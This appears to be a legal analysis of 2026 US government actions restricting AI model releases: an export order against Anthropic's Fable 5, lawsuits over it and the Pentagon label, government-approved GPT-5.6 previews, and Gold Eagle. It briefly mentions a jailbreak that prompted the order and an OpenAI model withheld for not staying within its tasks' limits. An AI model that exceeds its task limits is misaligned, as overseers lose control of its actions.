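Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the order. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

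### Suing over an order sent to someone else

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the plaintiff can trace to the government's action and that a ruling would cure (Dong 2026, *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*). The government could have argued that Legion was suing the wrong party, because Anthropic had cut off Legion after receiving a letter from Lutnick. Legion anticipated this argument, writing that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion’s access" and that the company had acted under threat of enforcement.

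Legion probably had standing. In *Bennett v. Spear*, the Supreme Court let ranchers challenge an opinion that one federal agency had sent to another, because the second agency had little practical choice but to follow it. Anthropic had no more choice than that agency, because the letter it received threatened it with criminal penalties. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court also let fuel producers challenge the approval of emission rules for carmakers.

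Legion's Canadian developers strengthened its case. The letter directly barred Anthropic from serving them without a licence, whereas Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationalities. The government might have argued that cutting off the Americans was Anthropic's own business decision, so a customer with an entirely American staff would have had a slightly weaker case against an order aimed at foreigners. A company based in Toronto could also have shown an injury, but it could not have relied on the Constitution, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights.

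### Which claims the export statute leaves open

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts anything officials do under the 2018 Act's export control provisions from the APA provisions in sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5. Legion's APA claim was therefore its weakest. Legion could have replied that the exemption does not cover an order the 2018 Act did not authorize. But if courts accepted that reply, any plaintiff could escape the exemption just by alleging that an agency had exceeded its powers.

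Two kinds of claim survive. The first is that the official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power Congress gave. Dong quotes the standard, which requires that the agency "plainly" exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Dong counts two earlier cases that challenged BIS's authority, and neither plaintiff could point to such a prohibition. FedEx made the argument about its liability for the contents of packages it carries, and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al*, 2020). A Chinese textile maker that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist was denied an injunction (*Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, 2021, on Midpage). In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

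This standard would have weakened Legion's most natural argument, that prompting a hosted model is not an export. A judge could agree that Commerce had misread its own regulations and still not find a plain breach of a clear prohibition. The missing process for identifying an emerging technology is a somewhat better ground for a challenge, because Congress made that process a condition of the power Lutnick used. The protection for informational materials comes closest to a specific prohibition, though it is unclear whether it covers a model's answers.

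That protection has already helped users in court. In 2020 Commerce tried to ban TikTok using emergency powers under the 1977 Act. Three people who made TikTok videos sued, and in *Marland v. Trump* a federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked the ban, finding that it probably violated the protection. The 1977 Act has no exemption from the APA, so the judge could apply the ordinary standard of review. But Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act, which does have an exemption, so Legion would have had to make much the same argument under a harder test.

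The second kind of surviving claim is constitutional. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts do not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress clearly said so, and Dong concludes that the 2018 Act does not bar them. MLex mentions no constitutional claim by Legion. The most obvious claim is that the government denied due process, but a customer would have struggled to make it. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew its approval of a nursing home, and the Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. Anthropic could have made a due process claim much more easily than Legion.

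### National security and mootness

Judges defer to officials on national security risks, but they have less reason to defer on what a statute means. Legion would therefore have done best to ask only whether Congress had given Commerce this power, and to avoid arguing about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. Dong recommends the same approach in a dispute over chip exports.

Legion's case also probably became moot when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after the company sued, because a court cannot set aside an order that no longer exists. But a case can continue if the government stops doing something voluntarily and might start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials took a man off the No Fly List and said he would not go back on it based on what they then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because that promise did not rule out listing him again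 for the same reasons.

Legion could have used the same argument. Commerce never conceded that the order was unlawful, and Kessler's testimony in July suggested that BIS might use such powers again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked Bloomberg what would stop officials from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI. The government would probably have answered that it had responded to one jailbreak, which Anthropic had since fixed.

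But Legion had little left to gain. Winning under the APA would have brought no damages, and Legion was unlikely to get compensation for a taking of property. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output during the First World War, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Dropping the suit made sense for a small company. But if most plaintiffs do the same, an agency can repeatedly use a legally doubtful power without a court ruling on it, as long as it lifts each order within a few weeks.

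### Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon label

Anthropic could easily have shown standing, and in June it was already suing the government in two courts over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had wanted a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, which would have ended Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then formally applied the label under two procurement laws.

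One of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets a company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there on 9 March and challenged the other designation in San Francisco the same day.

#### San Francisco

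Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the government had likely retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

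Lin could reach these conclusions because the government had to show her its record. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could switch off Claude in the middle of a military operation. In court, it offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. The official who wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat emailed the company two days later to say that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin also found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the technical mistake if anyone had asked it first.

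The judge treated Hegseth's online announcement about contractors as a final decision that a court could review because, though informal, it took effect immediately and threatened companies with the loss of Pentagon business. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban he announced.

#### Washington

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an armed conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute she applied, but it was applying a broader statute and also saw the facts differently.

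Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Lin had relied on the fact that a model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority replied that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic can limit what Claude does when it trains them. It held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found no retaliation, because Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. It considered any failure to give notice harmless, because the Pentagon later sent its evidence, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it.

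Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to target sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon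 Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### How much would carry over to the June order

Anthropic could not have used much of Lin's ruling against Commerce. Her APA findings rest on sections 558 and 706, and the 2018 export Act exempts actions taken under it from both. She also rejected Anthropic's one *ultra vires* claim, though that claim concerned the President's directive, not an export order.

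Her constitutional findings are more useful, but her finding of retaliation depended partly on public statements by Trump and Hegseth, including Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company". Lutnick's June letter was far more restrained, so retaliation would have been harder to prove.

Due process was probably Anthropic's best claim. In August, the D.C. Circuit held in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai that the Pentagon must normally notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before putting it on a public list of Chinese military companies. Officials can skip these steps if they show a particular need for urgency, which Commerce would surely have claimed in June. Even if Anthropic had won, it might have gotten only a fairer procedure, since the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

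### Why Anthropic negotiated in June

In principle, Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but it would have faced the presumption of denial and needed permission to serve foreign customers worldwide. Applying might also have looked like an admission that answering a prompt is an export. BIS's regulations allow some appeals within the agency, but these go to Kessler, who would have had to overrule a letter signed by his boss.

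Anthropic has said little about why it chose to talk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that when Legion sued, a company spokesperson said only that Anthropic was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

Anthropic had reasons besides speed to negotiate rather than sue. Lin had granted her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the talks over Fable took 18 days from the order to its withdrawal. But the D.C. Circuit had refused similar relief, so Anthropic could not count on a quick win. A win might not have lasted either, since Commerce could have sent a new letter with better reasons. Anthropic also needed officials' cooperation to launch later models.

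The two disputes also differed in what the government wanted. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up limits it considered essential to its purpose, and months of talks had failed. In June officials wanted stronger safeguards, which Anthropic could build, so a deal was possible and Anthropic was probably right to take it. But Anthropic also had the strongest case against the order, and its settlement left the order's legality unresolved for every other developer.

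### What customers could claim from Anthropic

Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. It relied on this right in its case against the government, but a customer might also consider suing Anthropic for breach of contract.

American contract law generally excuses a supplier that stops performing to obey a government order in good faith. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most states, applies this rule even if the order later proves invalid. Courts may not apply the Code to an online service, but general contract law has a similar rule. Legion's best argument for standing was that the government caused its loss because Anthropic acted only under threat. That argument would have damaged any claim against Anthropic, because it would also have supported Anthropic's excuse.

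An American customer with no foreign staff had a slightly better argument, because the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving such customers. Anthropic would have answered that it could not reliably separate them from the rest within hours. That answer is convincing for the first few days, but it would have weakened over several months, because Anthropic could have built a nationality check for business accounts in that time.

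Contracts for online services usually give the supplier further protection. They typically let the supplier suspend a service when the law requires, exclude liability for lost profits, and cap its liability at roughly what the customer has recently paid. Many also let it change or withdraw particular features. A subscriber who paid for Claude in general, and could still use Opus 4.8, may have received most of what the contract promised.

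Refunds depend on how a customer pays. A business that pays per token owes nothing for a model it cannot use, and could spend any prepaid credit on other models. A customer that had prepaid specifically for Fable would have a stronger claim to a refund, because a supplier excused from providing a service usually cannot keep the payment for it. But a refund would not cover the cost of idle engineers or a missed deadline.

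Large customers can negotiate better terms before the next order, such as prompt notice, a refund if they lose access to a named model, and the right to end the contract if a suspension lasts more than a month. Small customers usually have to accept the standard contract. Their most practical protection is to build software that can switch to another developer's model, though this would not help if an order covered several developers.

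## GPT-5.6 and release to customers approved by the government

On 25 June, two days after Legion sued over the order against Anthropic, news outlets reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model as well. Officials made the request in conversations with the company, and no report mentions a letter, a licence requirement or a stated penalty. Anyone challenging the request in court would therefore have had very little to show a judge.

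### The request and the call from Lutnick

OpenAI had expected the request. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 for the government for about a month, including at White House meetings with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The request came from the White House's ONCD and Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The April objection concerned a model that Anthropic was already supplying to partners.

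Altman told his staff about the plan on Wednesday 24 June. In a memo the next day, quoted by The Information, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on the same Wednesday, and accounts of the call differ. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick advised against even the limited launch until other agencies could sign off. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that he warned Altman not to release the model to the public without prior approval. All of these accounts come from anonymous sources. They range from Lutnick checking that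 his colleagues had done their work to Lutnick claiming a power to approve releases that no statute gives him. OpenAI opened the preview two days later, so either the other agencies signed off very quickly or OpenAI went ahead without approval from some of them.

The stated reason was the model's hacking ability. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cited a source who said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI similarly reported that the new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing about a third as much text. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the model stayed below its "Critical" threshold, because OpenAI was measuring against its own risk policy while officials were comparing the model with a competitor's. The government had not yet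 set the threshold that Executive Order 14409 called for.

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most powerful. The preview restricted access to all three. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. All three sizes showed gains in cyber tests, so officials may have had a reason to restrict the cheaper ones too, but they have not published one.

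### About 20 customers, approved one by one

The preview opened on 26 June with about 20 customers. OpenAI's announcement did not make clear what part the government played in choosing them, but the company told Fortune that it had sent names and the government had given feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Roytburg and Nolan also report that the government had approved the first customers. Together with Altman's memo, this makes it fairly clear that officials were deciding who got access, or at least that OpenAI treated their feedback as a decision. Nobody has said which officials read the names, what criteria they used, or whether they rejected anyone. O'Brien noted that OpenAI had not named any of the customers.

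OpenAI linked the preview to Executive Order 14409, under which developers and officials are to choose trusted partners together. Officials had not finished designing that procedure, so OpenAI and the administration were in effect testing it on a real product.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, continued its tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026). He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross as the officials involved. Quartz (2026) reported that reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Late on 7 July, the company announced a public launch for that Thursday and wrote that it was "expanding preview access globally now" (Engadget). General release followed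 on 9 July.

The preview lasted 13 days, and OpenAI might have needed some of that time anyway. Roytburg and Nolan report that the company had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before launch.

### OpenAI's objection and the White House's denial

OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing in its announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. The company agreed to the preview because it saw this as the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Altman sounded more positive on 9 July, when he told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The process was quick, but outsiders can't tell whether it was fair without knowing who applied and who got in.

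The White House denied that there was any approval process. An official told Axios on 8 July that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and that testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary. This is legally correct, because no statute required OpenAI to get permission, but it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI reported. According to Smillie, the company said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had approved the preview customers individually. The denial is also weakened by its timing, because OpenAI had already announced its launch date. Two weeks before the denial, when a public statement that OpenAI was free to ignore the request would have mattered, a White House official told CNN only that the administration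 was collaborating with developers on "shared approaches".

Critics called the arrangement licensing, including the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A court would consider the narrower question of whether officials had persuaded or coerced OpenAI.

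### Where persuasion ends

Officials may argue with a company as forcefully as they like, and they could hardly govern if they couldn't. But the First Amendment bars them from threatening to use the government's power to make a private party suppress speech.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission couldn't ban books or fine anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, but usually also reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer tended to visit soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One large distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that the distributor had been free to ignore the notices. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that people do not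 lightly disregard public officers' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers and banks. After a school shooting in 2018 she published letters urging these companies to reconsider their ties with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she also told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in private that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with it. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had a valid claim if it could prove this. They drew on four questions that lower courts had been using:

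- How did the official word the message, and in what tone?
- Did the official have regulatory power over the company?
- Did the company perceive a threat?
- Did the official mention adverse consequences?

None of the answers is decisive alone, and a threat can be implicit.

### Applying the four questions to OpenAI

By all accounts, the two White House offices asked politely. That is weak evidence that the request wasn't coercive, since Rhode Island's commission was also polite. The wording of Lutnick's call matters more, but it is the most poorly documented part of the story. "Advised against" and "warned against" are both journalists' paraphrases of what unnamed people said about a private conversation.

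Neither the ONCD nor OSTP can penalise a developer, but Lutnick can through export controls, which he had used against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman. It is doubtful that export law covers hosted models at all, but fear of it can still make a company comply. The distributor in Rhode Island complied without finding out whether a prosecutor could have won.

Much of the evidence about perceived threats comes from other people in the industry. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, News Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By late June, industry representatives were reluctant to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too, according to the Politico report that PYMNTS summarised. An adviser to several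 leading developers said it felt as if they were "walking on eggshells".

OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of a similar order cannot have started the cooperation, though it may well have affected how much OpenAI conceded. Altman's praise is weak evidence that OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, because he expected to go through the process again with the next model and, according to Quartz, was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. Privately, OpenAI was not happy about the delay, according to a person familiar with its thinking cited in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

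No report says that any official mentioned adverse consequences. In this respect, the OpenAI case looks quite different from *Vullo*, where the NRA alleged a specific bargain over specific violations. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that Lutnick didn't need to mention export controls, because the man he was speaking to had just seen a competitor lose two products because of them.

A lawsuit based on these facts might survive its first stage, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. *Vullo* reached the Supreme Court at that stage. To win, the plaintiff would need evidence of what Lutnick said, and probably testimony from Altman that he felt threatened. That testimony would contradict what Altman told CNBC.

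Motive is another difficulty for the argument. Vullo allegedly targeted the NRA because she disliked its views on guns. Officials seem to have worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to a computer network, and nobody has suggested that they objected to OpenAI's opinions. Anthropic could much more easily argue that officials objected to its opinions, given its public quarrel and the hostile posts about it by Trump and Hegseth.

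### Whether releasing a model is speech

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and no court has settled whether releasing an AI model is speech.

A developer would argue that the model's answers are words, and that its engineers express something when they decide what it will discuss and what it will refuse. Some precedents support this argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as expression, although it did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that merely follows each user's behaviour.

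The government would reply that OpenAI publishes no code when it offers hosted access, and that officials were concerned with what the model does, not what it says. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function. Courts have also been cautious about treating chatbot output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

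The argument that GPT-5.6's answers are protected speech is good for an essay on tax policy but poor for a working cyberattack on a bank. The June preview kept both from almost everyone, which would help OpenAI argue that the restriction was too broad. But a judge who accepted that the answers contain protected speech might still doubt that OpenAI had a constitutional right to launch on 26 June rather than 9 July, especially while its older models were on sale and could write the same essay.

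If releasing a model is not speech, the plaintiff cannot rely on the cases that treat informal pressure as unlawful in itself. He can still argue that officials acted without authority from Congress, but must then identify an official act that a court can review.

### Final agency action

The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows lawsuits over "final agency action", and a challenger would have had trouble with each word of the phrase.

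The President is not an agency, and neither is an office whose only function is to advise him. OSTP may be one. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that OSTP's predecessor was an agency because it evaluated federal research programmes as well as giving advice. The ONCD dates only from 2021, and its status is less clear. Commerce is certainly an agency, but by most accounts the White House made the request, and Commerce's part was a telephone call and some testing.

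*Action.* The Act's definition of a licence includes an "approval" or "other form of permission". If officials approved customers one by one, they arguably issued about 20 licences. The White House's denial helps the government here, because a permission that nobody needed is harder to call a licence.

The request would probably fail both parts of the *Bennett v. Spear* test for final agency action. The preview was temporary and OpenAI expected to add customers the next week, so officials were still deciding. The request also had no legal consequences, because OpenAI could have ignored it without breaking any law.

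Two cases show when courts will hear a challenge to an agency's finding or recommendation. In *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Army Corps told a peat-mining company that its land contained waters protected by federal law. The Supreme Court held that this finding was final, and so could be challenged in court, because the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2005), a wildlife agency recommended methods for checking whether a rare butterfly lived on a building site. Builders complained that in practice they had to follow the recommendations. The D.C. Circuit refused to hear the case because the methods were voluntary and ignoring them broke no rule. OpenAI was in much the same position as the builders.

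Informality alone does not rule out a lawsuit, as Judge Lin's ruling on Hegseth's online announcement showed. A challenger could argue that the June approvals, like that announcement, took effect immediately, because approved customers got the model and others did not. The government would answer that OpenAI ran the servers and decided whom to serve.

The rule sensibly protects the informal advice that officials give companies every day, which is often cheaper and faster for both sides than a formal decision. Officials would give much less of it if every phone call could end in court. But the rule also gives officials who want to influence a release a reason to put nothing in writing.

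### What an unapproved customer could do

A hypothetical company in Ohio maintains software for hospitals and wants Sol to check its code. It asks OpenAI for access on 26 June and is told that it is not on the list.

The company does not know whether officials rejected it or OpenAI never submitted its name. This would seriously weaken its case in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. The Ohio company has better evidence than they did, since Altman attributes the approvals to the government in his memo, but it would still have to show what happened to its own application.

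It matters little that officials pressured OpenAI and not the Ohio company. The publishers in *Bantam Books* sued over notices sent to a distributor, and the NRA sued over pressure on insurers. But those plaintiffs were the speakers officials wanted to silence. The Ohio company would have to rely on a right to receive information, which *Murthy* limited to people with a specific connection to the speaker. An existing OpenAI customer probably has such a connection.

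Any lawsuit would have had little time to make a difference. The company could have asked for an emergency order within days, but the dispute would have lost most of its point on 9 July. The company could not have won damages from federal officials either, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow such suits over retaliation for speech unless Congress provides for them. State officials are easier to sue, but even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

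The company could ask for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer, which is longer than the preview lasted, and they can withhold classified material and trade secrets. The company could also write to the Commerce Department to ask whether it needed approval. If the White House's position is accurate, the answer should be no, and the company could show the reply to OpenAI. OpenAI might still refuse, but it would have to explain the refusal as its own decision.

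For most customers it made more sense to use GPT-5.5 and wait, because two weeks without a new model is a small loss. The loss is larger if a competitor is on the list of approved customers, or if the list is a standing one, like the one the administration drew up afterwards.

### The cryptography request of December 2026

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

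They answered on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The companies have a better free-speech argument against the NSA, which wanted to limit what they studied, than they had in June, when officials wanted to decide who could use a finished product. Scientific papers are speech, and a threat meant to stop researchers from publishing a proof would closely resemble the threats in *Bantam Books*. The NSA has asked for this kind of restraint before. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication,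 and some did.

The NSA also had less direct power over the companies than Lutnick did, because it cannot require a licence for research. It still has influence, because its director sets the threshold for covered frontier models and the agency is a customer for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also answered together, which makes it harder to punish either one alone. In June OpenAI was on its own, and it had a launch date to protect while a competitor's products were off the market.

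The companies' answer is limited evidence for the White House's claim that developers can say no, because they gave the NSA part of what it wanted and did not publicly refuse the rest. A challenge to the request under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably fail for the same reason as in June: a company that continues its research breaks no law.

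## Gold Eagle and the list of trusted partners

The approvals for GPT-5.6 applied to about 20 customers and stopped mattering when the model went on sale on 9 July. Five days later, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. By the end of that week, CNBC had reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which companies could use new models early. If the report was right, June's improvised arrangement was becoming a standing one.

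### What Gold Eagle does

AI models have made software flaws easy to find, but someone still has to sort them. If ten companies use the same model to scan the same open-source program, its volunteer maintainers may get the same bug report ten times, mixed in with false alarms. Gold Eagle collects reports from government and industry, checks them, ranks them and coordinates the patches. According to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the initiative should also reduce duplicate scanning, and had already begun to take in and rank flaws by its launch.

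The Treasury, the Defense Department and CISA run Gold Eagle, in what K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes as "voluntary collaboration" with industry. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 consists of the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. It does not include anyone from the Commerce Department, whose export rules took Fable 5 off the market in June.

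In its launch announcement, the White House described frontier AI as a tool for finding flaws and did not mention approving access to models. It wrote that Gold Eagle would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so it was not claiming a new power. The executive order also treats the clearinghouse and trusted partners separately, setting up the former in Section 2(d) and addressing the latter in Section 3.

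Gold Eagle and the list of trusted partners are still linked in practice. The best tool for the scanning that Gold Eagle coordinates is often a model that is not yet on sale, so the officials who coordinate the scanning will want a say in who has the model. Most of the six are also responsible for the voluntary review under Section 3.

The White House did not name the companies taking part, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, found that the launch gave little detail about how the system works. The announcement also does not explain how Gold Eagle protects its own data. This is a serious omission, because a collection of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and the government has lost such material before. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a hacking technique stolen from the NSA.

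### The CNBC report and the White House denial

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, published on 17 July, cites two people familiar with the matter for its central claim, that the administration was starting to dictate who could use the latest models. Its more specific claims each come from a single source. One anonymous person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" companies. One person, possibly the same one, said partner lists like those of Glasswing and Daybreak would in future need explicit government approval.

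Other outlets repeated the story without adding evidence. Quartz (2026) attributed it to CNBC. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the two companies' lists "now require government approval", but CNBC's source was describing what would happen from then on.

A White House official gave CNBC almost the same denial that Axios had reported nine days earlier, saying that companies decide the "timing and scope" of a release. The denial remains hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 approvals. It is also unclear whether "scope" includes the names on an early list, so an official could sincerely deny approving releases while telling a developer which partners to drop.

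CNBC's account was believable because officials had approved customers for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. But it relied on one person's prediction, which did not establish a rule. What developers did with their next models is better evidence.

### Releases from July to October

On 21 July, Google announced that it had made a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release (Fortune, 2026). This shows that the government had early access, but not that officials chose any of Google's customers.

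GPT-6 Astra is a better test of whether officials would insist on approving a list, because they had strong reason to do so for this model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The release began two days later with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's own programme for defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Microsoft offered the model through its own Limited Access Program, which Sweetman and Moneypenny announced the same day in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By 4 September, business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month were getting it too, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

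A few companies got the model earlier. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes comments from the trading firm Jane Street, the legal AI company Harvey and others on how the model did in their own tests, so they must have had it before 3 September. OpenAI did not say how long they had it or who picked them.

OpenAI was slower to release Astra's advanced hacking abilities. At launch, the model would review and patch code but would not write an attack to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to this ability first, and planned to extend access over the following weeks through Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for common defensive tasks.

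OpenAI did not mention officials choosing anyone in either post. In June it had said publicly that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so its silence in September suggests that it received no similar request for Astra. This is not conclusive, because by September the administration had shown its review rules only to participating companies, which may have agreed not to discuss them.

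Later that month OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model because, the company said, it was not good enough at staying within the limits of its tasks (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The decision is consistent with the White House's claim that companies control their own releases, but because OpenAI was holding a model back, it is little evidence that companies are free to launch them.

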